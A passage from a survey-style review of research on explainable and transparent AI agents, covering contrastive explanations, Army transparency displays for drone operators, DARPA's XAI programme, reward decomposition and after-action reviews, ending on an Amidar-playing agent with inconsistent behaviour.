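| Robot mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
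| Drone gave supplies to a responder | It was with the responder and held the supplies, which it had not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | It did not have the supplies and was not at the depot | No significant preference |

The foil matters more to these preferences than length. The first four contrastive explanations all give a single reason, so length alone doesn't account for the differences. "I have a spatula" explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air, but Winikoff suggests that participants may not have considered tossing it a likely alternative. If they were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, they needed to know that the first side was done, which only the full explanation mentioned. The drone's explanation similarly leaves out the low battery and explains only why the drone flew towards the charger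 instead of charging at once. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

Participants who received contrastive explanations trusted the agents more than those who received full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and between 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. The contrastive group was also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two situations, but felt they understood it better in only one of the six (*p* = 0.04). If the type of explanation made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly.

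The drone's full explanations also contained a mistake. In the last two situations its job was to deliver supplies, but the full explanations included guiding the responder as its task. The contrastive explanations left that reason out, so some of the lower trust in the drone may come from the mistake rather than the length of the full explanations.

Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust without an explanation was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. In the spatula and charging situations, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the agent had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff describes this as a loss of trust, but the difference in trust itself was not significant. He suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. He also cites a similar result from Kaptein and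 colleagues' study of a health application for children with diabetes, in which participants were less likely to follow the application's recommendations when it explained them.

Winikoff describes the systems in his survey as trustworthy, so the loss of confidence was a bad outcome. The survey can't show whether explanations would help people notice when an agent is wrong. None of the explanations mentioned a preference, so the survey also didn't test the type of reason people had liked most in the earlier surveys.

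### Explaining while working together

The people in that survey only read about the agents. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 16 people work with a BDI agent in a computer game called BlocksWorld for Teams. The person and the agent had to find six coloured blocks in different rooms and deliver them in a given order as fast as possible. Each could carry one block at a time and see the blocks in a room only from inside it. They couldn't see each other, so without messages they might search the same room twice or both fetch the same block.

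Each person played once with an agent that explained its actions and once with one that didn't, and half of them played with the explaining agent first. Both versions were transparent in that they reported what they saw and did, for example that a room was empty or that the agent was going to Room B3. The explaining version also gave the goal of its actions, such as going to Room B3 to search for an orange block.

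Teams took about as long with the explanations (596 seconds on average) as without them (593 seconds, *p* = 0.95). But people said they had a significantly clearer idea of what the agent was doing when it gave explanations, rating this 6.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.1 without. Fifteen of the 16 thought the explaining agent gave just enough information, whereas 10 thought the other gave too little. They rated their understanding of the agent's reasons almost the same with and without explanations, at 5.9 and 5.7, even though reasons were what the explanations added. People may have taken "to search for an orange block" as a fuller description of the action rather than a reason for it.

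Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons why performance did not improve. Reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as the better coordination saved. Many players correctly assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so they had little to learn from its explanations. The agent's purpose was often obvious from its actions. Luck in finding blocks and confusion between similar colours added noise. Explanations that covered only goals may also have been less useful than ones that also described the agent's strategy.

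The experiment also had only 16 players, and their completion times varied by roughly 100 seconds from person to person, so it could easily have missed a true difference of a minute. Harbers and colleagues think a larger group would probably not have changed the result, because the two averages were so close. They propose repeating the test with a less capable partner, such as a colour-blind agent. Its behaviour would be harder to guess, and explanations might help people adapt to it sooner.

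### Agents that nobody wrote plans for

All these explanations depend on a programmer having written the goals, conditions and plans. A neural network that has learned to act from rewards has no plan library, so Winikoff's algorithm has no tree to search. Someone could write a tree that matches the network's usual behaviour, but the network would not have used it to choose its actions, so explanations drawn from the tree would be plausible but would not describe how the network made its choices.

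One way to make a learned policy easier to understand is to give it an upper layer that people can read. The agent in Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, plays a cooking game by first choosing a named subtask, such as picking up an onion, and then the movements that carry it out. Because the subtask directs the movements, its name helps explain them. The name doesn't explain why the network chose that subtask, and teammates can't be sure from it what the agent will do next, because the agent chooses again at every time step.

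Another reply is to ascribe goals to the finished agent from the outside. The method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* needs only observations of what an agent does and what happens as a result. A person decides how to describe the situations, for example by whether the agent is holding an onion, and proposes desires the agent might have, such as delivering soup. The method then calculates how strongly the agent's behaviour at each point supports each desire. The calculation can show that a proposed desire explains little of what the agent does, which a casual observer using the intentional stance might never notice. The resulting intentions still describe a pattern in the agent's behaviour, not the process that produced it. Winikoff suggests using such graphs to extend contrastive explanations to agents without a BDI design.

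## Army displays that show an agent's plan, reasons and forecast

An operator who supervises several military drones and ground robots has little time to plan every route, so a software agent may plan the routes and ask for her approval. She has to decide from what is on her screen. No vehicle has moved yet, so she can't infer the agent's purpose from movement, as the person at the table could with the robot arm.

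*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a list of what that screen should show. Jessie Chen and most of her co-authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their model, called SAT for short, has three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). It also draws on Rao and Georgeff's BDI architecture, because the operator needs to know the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions.

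### What each level puts on the screen

Suppose a boat has gone missing near a base. Two drones could search for it, and the agent recommends sending Drone B even though Drone A is closer.

| Level | Question | What the operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the agent propose, and what for? | The goal of finding the boat, Drone B's route as a dashed line on a map, and its position, speed and fuel |
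| 2 | Why this plan? | A large but faint icon for Drone A, which would arrive first but has the wrong camera for fog, and a no-fly zone that explains the bend in Drone B's route |
| 3 | What will probably happen, and how sure is the agent? | An arrival time, the chance of success, a wide band around the projected route, and a note that fog may slow the drone |

The dashed line comes from an existing prototype, where it turns solid once the operator confirms the plan. The icons follow Kilgore and Voshell's proposal to make a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can arrive and more opaque the better it suits the task. An operator who saw only level 1 might think the agent had overlooked the closer drone.

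In Verhagen's terms, level 1 is transparency and level 2 is explanation, but Chen and her co-authors call all three levels transparency. The levels don't have to build on one another. An operator with only seconds to decide may need the proposed action and its likely outcome but not the reasons.

Level 3 is hard to display well because people misread probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the odds increase from 19:1 to 99:1. People also take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, so the same forecast can lead to different decisions depending on whether the screen shows the chance of success or of failure. Chen and colleagues suggest giving military outcomes as chances of success, and using ranges or pictures instead of bare numbers, though they say research has not settled the best way to show uncertainty. They are also wary of putting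 too much into one picture. One experimental icon used panels of different colours and positions to show five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a system, so operators would have had to memorise many combinations, some nearly identical.

SAT specifies what information to show but not how the agent should produce it. A BDI planner can take its level 2 information from its own records, but Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues note in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (2019) that a deep neural network may need an extra layer of processing to make its results interpretable.

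### Knowing when to refuse

The display is supposed to help the operator decide when to follow the agent. If the agent is right, she can accept its plan or override it needlessly. If the agent is wrong, she can accept the plan or replace it with a better one or another bad one. An operator who accepts every plan will accept all the good ones, so an experiment has to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

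Chen's team did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns that the agent's weather report is hours old should trust its route less. They expected workload to rise, but thought level 3 might offset part of the increase by giving the operator results she would otherwise have to calculate.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested these ideas with college students. (UxV means an unmanned vehicle of any type.) Each student managed a mixed group of vehicles. Before receiving each mission, the student monitored the vehicles and read four intelligence messages, two of them relevant to the task. For each mission, the agent offered a top recommendation, Plan A, and a second choice, Plan B.

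Every student completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The first display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a wheel whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, using semi-transparent wedges and vehicle icons, along with text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". In three missions per block, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

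*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports that students accepted about 76% of the correct recommendations when they saw the plans alone, 87% when they also saw the reasoning, and 89% when the uncertainty was added. Each block contained five correct recommendations, so the 11-point increase with the reasoning meant that the average student accepted about half a recommendation more per block. The further two-point increase was not significant.

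Rejecting an agent's bad plans matters at least as much as accepting its good ones. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, report that students did both best when the display showed the most information. Neither workload nor response time rose as the display showed more, although earlier research had suggested they might. In a study by Helldin and colleagues, for example, people classified targets more accurately when they could see how uncertain the sensor readings were, but they took longer and had a higher workload.

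Reasons were useful in Mercado's experiment partly because of the kind of error it tested. An operator who sees that the agent chose a vehicle for its speed, and knows that the commander cares more about staying hidden, can tell that the plan is wrong. She could not so easily catch a mistake in the agent's data, such as a wrong figure for a drone's fuel use, and the experiment did not test such errors. The agent was also simulated, so the result doesn't show that a working planner could supply equally useful reasons.

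The students' trust in the agent also rose with transparency, although an agent that is wrong in three out of eight missions doesn't obviously deserve more trust. Chen, Lakhmani and their co-authors suggest that when an agent reveals its uncertainty, people come to trust it to know its own limits. This fits Bhaskara's account, in which trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. People could trust an agent more in this sense and still reject more of its bad plans. A general trust rating can't distinguish this kind of trust from more confidence in whatever the agent recommends.

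### A slower replication

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, also studied a simulated agent that helped people defend a base with a group of unmanned vehicles. They moved the agent's reasons and forecasts to a separate area below the map, mostly as text and sliding bars. They also separated projected outcomes from uncertainty, which Mercado's fullest display had combined. One version of their display showed plans and reasoning, a second added projected outcomes, and a third added uncertainty.

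The uncertainty messages stated what the agent did not know and what it was assuming. In one example, the agent did not know how long a search would take and was assuming that the missing man would be found quickly. An operator with reason to expect a long search can see from this that the agent has planned for the wrong case, and act accordingly.

People again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise. But this time they responded more slowly as the display showed more, probably because they spent longer reading. That delay may be acceptable when planning a patrol but not when a vehicle is under fire. The rearranged layout could also have slowed them, so the two experiments don't show how much time the extra information adds.

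People may also dislike a display that helps them. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an earlier evaluation of a vehicle-management display based on SAT, performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. In Mercado's experiment, usability rose with transparency.

The replication had no display that showed only the plans, so it could not test the largest effect in Mercado's results, which was the gain from adding reasons. Bhaskara also found that the first published account of the replication gave too few statistics to tell whether the differences in correct acceptance were significant.

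### How stable the benefits are

Bhaskara's review covers five sets of experiments from 2015 and 2016, including Mercado's. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance. Adding further information sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made performance worse. Workload and response time mostly stayed the same, and the effects on trust and usability were inconsistent. The results are hard to combine because the tasks differed and "high transparency" could mean adding a forecast, a statement of uncertainty or a further reason, depending on the experiment. Only one of the five sets measured situation awareness.

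Selkowitz and colleagues used the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The squad can't stop to read paragraphs, so the robot's display uses icons that people can understand at a glance. One icon shows the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time or fuel. Others show its predicted use of resources, and blurred areas around hazards show that their location is uncertain.

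Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot. The researchers tested their awareness of the robot with questions that had right and wrong answers, not with self-ratings. Participants predicted the robot's future state better when the display included its forecasts. They also understood its reasoning better when the display added forecasts to the reasons. Seeing what the robot expected may have helped them work out why its motive led to that action. These effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between displays.

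Wright and colleagues found a case in which one extra fact undid the benefit of an explanation. Their participants guided a convoy through a simulated city with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. Participants also had to watch for threats and answer messages from headquarters. RoboLeader's messages came in three versions:

- The shortest said only that it recommended a change to the convoy's path.
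- The next added a reason, such as dense fog in the area.
- The longest also said how old the report was, for example one hour.

In the first experiment, participants knew about their original route but not the proposed one. Those who received a reason chose routes better and were less inclined to accept RoboLeader's proposals uncritically, without reporting more workload. But when RoboLeader also gave the age of the report, participants performed about as badly as those who received no reason. The age of a fog report is relevant because fog can clear in an hour, but participants were already busy and had to work out for themselves what it meant for the route. A message that the fog had probably cleared might have worked better, though the experiment did not test one.

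Participants performed best when RoboLeader gave only a reason, but they trusted it more when it gave no reason or gave both a reason and the report's age. A designer who chose the message with the highest trust rating would therefore have got worse performance.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons helped them much less. With the longer messages, people who had described themselves as unlikely to be complacent about automation performed better than those who had described themselves as likely to be. The longer messages seemed to harm the more complacent group more than they helped anyone. An operator who can already compare the routes may need fewer reasons from the agent, so how much the agent should explain depends on what the operator knows as well as what the agent knows.

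What a display should show also depends on how much time there is to act. Barnes and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car. A display that suggests an immediate action may lead the driver to intervene wrongly, or to take over too late to avoid a crash. They would leave emergency responses to the car and use the display to warn of traffic and pedestrians further ahead, while the driver still has time to think.

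### When the agent needs to know what the person wants

Mercado's agent made its mistakes because it lacked information that the participant had. When the agent showed its reasons, the participant could catch those mistakes but had no way to give it the missing information to get a better plan. Chen, Lakhmani and their co-authors addressed this in 2018 with the Dynamic SAT model, a two-way version of the original. In it, the person and the agent share their goals, reasoning and expectations with each other, and keep each other informed about their parts of the work.

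The robot mule's display already shows what the robot infers the squad is doing, so a soldier can see when the inference is wrong. An earlier model by Lyons, which Bhaskara describes, distinguishes what a robot should disclose about itself and its surroundings from what it should disclose about its understanding of its human partner. The second category goes beyond what the mule shows to include who is responsible for which task and whether the person seems tired or overloaded. A robot that detects fatigue could tell the person and offer to take over some of the work.

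Intent is the most important thing to share in military planning. A commander's intent is an overall objective, often with several parts, such as taking a position quickly and with the fewest casualties. Subordinates may abandon the plan if they find a better way to achieve that objective. An agent given only a list of steps cannot do the same, because it hasn't been given their purpose.

Barnes and his co-authors give the example of an agent that sends a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as the task becomes more urgent. The operator can either tell the agent that timeliness now matters more and let it produce a new plan, or propose sending a drone and let the agent work out the consequences.

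The first response amounts to changing the weights in a calculation. Suppose that the agent scores each plan from 0 to 1 for speed and endurance, with a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on endurance:

score = 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × endurance

If speed has a weight of 0.3 and endurance a weight of 0.7, the ground robot, which scores 0.4 for speed and 0.9 for endurance, gets a total of 0.75. A drone that scores 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for endurance gets 0.62, so the agent sends the robot. If the operator swaps the weights, the robot's total falls to 0.55 and the drone's rises to 0.78. The agent now recommends the drone, and the operator can see that the recommendation changed because she changed the priorities.

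A change like this affects all three levels. A new goal brings different constraints, which change the forecast. The forecast can also change the plan. If the drone meets a strong headwind, the forecast no longer matches the goal and the agent has to plan again. The operator, whom Barnes and his co-authors describe as the senior partner, can intervene at any point, and her decision overrides the agent's.

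Researchers built a planning system called IMPACT along these lines. The operator chooses a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre such as checking a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. She then sets priorities for timeliness, sensors and weapons. The system returns several plans and shows how well each meets those priorities. At the end of the project, military experts on active service used IMPACT in simulated missions, which demonstrated that people and software could plan together in this way. The hardest part of the project was getting the separate reasoning programs to work as a single system that the operator could talk to.

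The experiments on SAT offer little evidence about two-way communication. Their decisions were static, so nothing a participant decided in one trial affected the next. In a real mission, a bad choice at noon can leave a drone short of fuel at one o'clock, and both partners have to keep track of what has changed. They have to do much of this without explicit messages. A person told to put a glass of water down looks for a table because she understands the purpose of the request. An agent that can't make such inferences will have to ask, and each question distracts the operator from other tasks.

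### Trusting a machine as a handler trusts a dog

These displays all try to help people judge an agent by giving them information about each decision. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) instead proposes that people in high-stakes fields such as medicine and war at first treat an opaque autonomous system much as they would a working dog, and see themselves as its handlers rather than its users. A handler can't ask a dog for its reasons, but learns through training and long experience what it does well, when it tends to fail and how it behaves when something is wrong. On this view, trust in an opaque system comes more from familiarity than from explanations, and the handler is responsible for what the system does.

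Wood defines artificial intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system will probably always be somewhat unpredictable, however good its display. Soldiers may also have to decide within seconds, without outside help. Wood therefore doubts that technical solutions can fully solve the problem and puts more weight on how people train with and use these systems.

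He also objects to treating trust as a single quantity. Drawing on work by Malle and Ullman, he separates trust that a system is capable and reliable (performance trust) from trust that it is sincere and ethical (moral trust). A targeting system might hit enemy vehicles reliably without checking for civilians nearby. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A single trust score would not show that a soldier could reasonably trust the first more to hit its target and the second more to respect the laws of war.

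Some of the evidence on displays supports Wood. RoboLeader's longest message shows that a true and relevant fact can make decisions worse. Barnes and his co-authors also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people trusted robots that were not always reliable if the robots explained their suggestions. Explanations may therefore lead people to trust an agent more than its reliability justifies.

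But familiarity mainly teaches people how reliable a system is in general, and the operator has to judge each plan individually. Someone who had worked with Mercado's agent for years would know that it was right about five times in eight. If she knew nothing else, her best policy would be to accept every plan, and she would be wrong about three times in eight. An experienced operator might also learn that the agent tends to miss the commander's latest instructions, but to use that knowledge she would still need to see what the agent had taken into account this time.

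Long experience can also make people less careful. Barnes and his co-authors describe a paradox in which people rely more on automation the better it performs, even when it is wrong. A handler who has seen a system succeed hundreds of times may be the least likely to notice a rare failure. Her experience may also become outdated, because a machine's behaviour can change faster than a dog's. A software update can change it overnight, and a system that adapts to its environment may change even without an update.

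The two approaches can support each other. SAT's third level includes the agent's past performance, so a display could show a new operator how often the agent's routes have failed in fog, giving her some of the kind of knowledge that a dog handler takes years to gain. Training could teach her what the display's warnings mean in practice. A dog handler also relies on signs in the moment, such as the dog hesitating at a doorway. An opaque machine may give no such sign unless its designers provide one, for example by having it show its uncertainty.

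## DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

The Army's displays were designed for agents that could give their reasons. Hand-written planners often can, but by the mid-2010s many of the most capable AI systems had learned their behaviour from data, and even their engineers often couldn't say why a system acted as it did. DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme funded research on this problem from 2017 to 2021.

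Its aim was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" what Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, called artificially intelligent partners. David Gunning created the programme and managed it until 2019. Appropriate trust is the same thing as calibrated trust. Gunning wanted users to be able to find out:

- why the system did something
- why it didn't do something else
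- when it succeeds
- when it fails
- when they can trust it
- how to correct its errors

The questions "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern a single decision, and a BDI agent can often answer them from its own records. Knowing when a system succeeds or fails requires knowing how it behaves across many situations. For example, an operator may understand why a drone chose today's route but not know that it performs poorly in fog.

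In *XAI*, a short article in *Science Robotics*, Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019) argue that a system should explain what it can do, what it understands, what it has done, what it is doing now and what it expects to happen next. It should also disclose the important information it is acting on. Answering questions is not enough, because a user can't ask about a weakness she has no reason to suspect. They also distinguish explaining a decision from explaining a competence, which includes telling users about blind spots, the kinds of solution that a system can never find.

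### Eleven teams and two kinds of problem

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes how DARPA divided the work. Eleven teams from universities and companies each developed an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. The UCLA team's work included a robot that explained how it opened medicine bottles. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on testing. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

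The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a system searches large collections of images, video and text for things that might interest an intelligence analyst, such as two trucks being loaded. It raises many false alarms, and the analyst decides which findings to report or pursue. In autonomy, a system learns a policy for a simulated vehicle or game character through reinforcement learning. It explains its behaviour after a mission, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next. Five teams worked on analytics, three on autonomy and three on both.

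Explanations for the autonomy problem thus had to meet lower demands than those in many human-agent teams, because an operator reviewing a finished mission can pause and reread them. A firefighter searching a house with a robot has to understand the robot before they reach the next door.

### Three ways to explain a learned system

DARPA grouped the technical work into three strategies. One of them, deep explanation, involved changing or adding to a neural network so that it produced explanations along with its answers. The team at Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, matched individual neurons in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons were active, the system could generate the explanation that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

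Another form of deep explanation trains a second network to write the reasons for the first network's output. Gunning's (2017) progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a system that identifies a downy woodpecker and cites its colouring and the red spot on its crown. However, the second network can learn what people usually say about woodpeckers without learning which features the first network used. If the first network had recognised the bird from the bark behind it, the sentence about the red spot would be plausible but would not describe how the network identified it.

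The strategy of interpretable models avoids this risk by using a model that people can read. The University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of models that includes decision trees, and used it to recognise activities in cooking videos. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether there is a knife in the picture, then whether the knife is moving, and then whether there is food under it. The path through the tree is a faithful explanation because the model used that path to reach its answer.

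Model induction leaves the original system unchanged. Researchers vary its inputs, record how its outputs change, and build a simpler model that approximates its behaviour. One well-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a single input and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. The formula shows which features mattered most near that input. LIME works on any system because it needs only inputs and outputs, but the formula may be a poor approximation.

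*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises LIME and similar tools for blurring the distinction between correlation and causation. An explanation may also highlight a variable that has no statistical relationship with the outcome. This criticism covers two different problems. If a medical system relies on an irrelevant mark in the corner of a scan, an explanation that points to the mark is faithful and useful, because it shows the doctor that the system is unsound. The doctor is misled only if she concludes that the mark is related to the disease. If the system ignored the mark but the fitted formula included it, the explanation is false.

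### What counted as a good explanation

For the first evaluations, each team had to compare four conditions:

- **With explanation:** the system explained every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Without explanation:** people used the same system but saw no explanations.
- **Partial explanation:** the researchers removed parts of the explanation to see which parts mattered.
- **Control:** people used a leading system of the ordinary kind, which could not explain itself.

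Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. Comparing the system with the control shows whether the team gave up accuracy to make it explainable.

The evaluation framework also listed several measures, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. The examples below show how a researcher might apply them to a drone operator.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
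|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance | Experts check it against a list |
| Satisfaction | Whether the user finds it clear, complete and useful | She rates it on a scale |
| Mental model | Whether she understands the system and can predict it | She says which route the drone will take in a storm |
| Task performance | Whether she does her job better | Researchers count successful missions |
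| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether she knows when to rely on the system and when not to | Researchers compare the missions she delegates with those the drone can complete |
| Correctability | Whether she can find and fix errors | She identifies a fault in the drone's route planning |

DARPA described correctability as "extra credit".

A mental model is hard to measure because people can't reliably report how good theirs is. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) notes that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems. It suggests asking users to draw a diagram of how the system works, which researchers can compare with an expert's. In another method, users write their own explanation and then see an expert's list of good and bad explanations.

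DARPA had planned to finish by testing all the systems on common problems. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that the agency instead let the teams explore a wider range of problems. In the last year, the Navy's evaluators scored how well each team had designed its user studies. This probably improved the studies, but the programme can't show which of the three strategies works best, because the teams tested them on different tasks with different people.

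DARPA had asked the psychology team for a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. This proved too difficult, so the team instead produced descriptive models of how people come to understand a system, and these helped in designing the studies.

### Splitting a decision into rewards

The Oregon State University team wanted people to be able to say when they would let an agent play a strategy game for them. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how the researchers' ideas about explanation changed over several studies.

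They began with a simple game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and chooses which one to attack. Like the agents that Yau and colleagues examined, it takes the action with the highest value. That value is a single total, so it doesn't show what the agent expects to gain.

Reward decomposition splits that total into parts. The designers sort the rewards into types that people can understand, such as damage to the enemy and losses of their own, and the agent learns a separate value for each type. Suppose that an agent in a strategy game is choosing between attacking and defending, with these invented values:

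| | Damage to the enemy | Own losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +60 | −25 | +35 |
| Defend | +20 | −5 | +15 |
| Attack minus defend | +40 | −20 | +20 |

The agent attacks because the total for attacking is 20 points higher. The bottom row breaks this difference into 40 more points expected from damage, minus 20 more points expected in losses. An observer who thinks the agent is being reckless can see that it predicted the losses and that the expected gain from damage outweighed them.

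*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general formula. If *R(s, a)* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *c* stands for a type of reward, then

*R(s, a)* = the sum, over all types, of *R_c(s, a)*

*Q(s, a)* = the sum, over all types, of *Q_c(s, a)*

where *Q* is the total of present and expected future rewards. The second equation follows from the first because it makes no difference whether someone adds up the future rewards by date or by type. All the parts must assume the same future behaviour, however. An agent that estimated the most damage it could possibly do and the fewest losses it could possibly suffer might be describing two different ways of playing, and the parts would no longer add up to the value of either.

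With many types of reward, even the bottom row can become too long to read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shorter version, called a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only enough of the advantages to outweigh the disadvantages. If attacking also offered 10 points for territory and 2 for repairs, the explanation could leave both out, because the 40 points for damage already exceed the 20 points in losses.

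These explanations are faithful in that the agent chooses by comparing the totals of these bars. But the bars show forecasts, which may be wrong, and they don't show which events the agent expects to produce the rewards. Yau and colleagues' table of expected visits would help, because it divides the total by future situation and action instead of by type of reward. The designers also have to choose the types of reward before training, so an explanation can't mention a consideration they didn't list.

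### Testing the explanations on 124 people

Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars with 124 people who had no training in AI. One group saw the bars, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that the agent's network was weighing most heavily. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw no explanations. Each person worked through 14 of the agent's decisions in a two-hour session. For each one, they predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

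Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw none. Reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than saliency maps did, but in every group the success rate varied greatly from one decision to the next. The researchers found no evidence that any group's predictions improved with practice.

The two measures can disagree because they test different knowledge. Someone can write correctly that the agent weighs damage against losses, yet mispredict its choice when the two are nearly balanced. Counting correct predictions is also harsh in such cases, because it scores the agent's close second choice the same as the worst quadrant. The result was still disappointing, because the programme was meant to tell users how a system would behave. Dodge and colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation was best.

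### Showing what the agent expects to happen

The researchers then wondered whether people struggled to form a coherent model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own. They built a second agent that learned to predict what would happen in its game and chose its actions by looking ahead.

The new game, based on StarCraft II, was a tug-of-war in which two AI players bought military units or invested in their economies at the end of each 30-second round. One part of the agent predicted the next situation, another ranked the possible actions so that the agent could ignore unpromising ones, and a third evaluated the positions at the end of the look-ahead. Together they produced a search tree, with the current situation at the root and possible futures on the branches.

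The tree is a complete record of how the agent reached its decision, so reading all of it would give a user a faithful explanation. Because it is far too big to read, the interface showed a selection of branches, with small pictures of the predicted situations, and let users open more. The tree shows what the agent predicts will happen, which makes it easier to check than a BDI agent's plan tree, which shows how the agent's actions serve its goals. A user can wait a round and see whether the prediction was right.

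The researchers showed 11 students the full look-ahead and 11 others a one-level tree, which is all that an agent without a predictive model could offer. They then counted the students' statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations. The look-ahead group made 48 such statements and the other group made 20. Ten of the 11 students in the look-ahead group made at least one, compared with 5 of the 11 in the other group.

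These counts suggest that people used the fuller explanation more, but don't show that they understood the agent better, because a display with more in it gives people more to talk about. The "bug reports", 9 against 4, also included remarks that the explanation itself was confusing.

### An Army review procedure for agents

The researchers noticed that each student had to invent a method for studying the agent as well as work out how it behaved. The US Army had faced a similar problem in training, and in the mid-1970s it developed the after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Fire crews and medical teams have since adopted it.

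Dodge and colleagues adapted it into after-action review for AI. A facilitator runs the review and an assessor judges the agent:

1. The facilitator defines the domain, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a decision.
4. The assessor says what actually happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened.
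6. The assessor writes down what the decision has taught them about the agent.
7. The assessor draws general lessons from all the decisions.

They repeat steps 3 to 6 for each decision they examine. In the earliest study, 11 people reviewed a game with 22 decisions and answered the questions on index cards at every third decision. They first wrote what they thought should happen in the next three rounds. Then they watched those rounds, described them, looked at the explanation and said why they thought the agent had acted as it did. Finally, they suggested changes to its decisions.

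The researchers asked people to predict the agent's choice first so that they would have something to compare it with. Someone who sees an explanation first can easily find it reasonable and move on. The researchers did not test this part of the procedure separately.

For the main test, the researchers asked people who knew strategy games but not AI to find 10 flaws that had arisen naturally in an agent's reasoning during training. Everyone saw the same explanations, but only some people followed the review procedure. Those who did made an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the others (*p* < 0.0001).

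People who are repeatedly asked questions will make more reports, so the researchers also checked whether the reports were right. Recall is the share of the real flaws that a person finds, and precision is the share of their reports that describe a real flaw. If there were 10 real flaws and someone made 12 reports, 6 of which each described a different real flaw, recall would be 60% and precision 50%. People who followed the procedure scored significantly higher on both. The improvement in precision is more telling, because merely encouraging people to report anything suspicious would have led to more false alarms.

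The researchers came to see explanation as a form of teaching, in which the exercises matter as much as the material. Their procedure suits someone deciding in advance whether to rely on an agent, but it would be too slow for someone who has to respond to the agent immediately.

### An agent that had memorised its moves

In all these studies the researchers assumed that the agent had a reason for each action, but the team led by Charles River Analytics, a research company, found that its agent seemed not to. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained the agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished most or all of the first level. Sometimes it ran towards an enemy and turned into a side street at the last moment, which looked like deliberate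 dodging.

The researchers wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. They hoped to say that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have carried straight on. But when they changed the situation, the agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern. After much debugging of the explanation software, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

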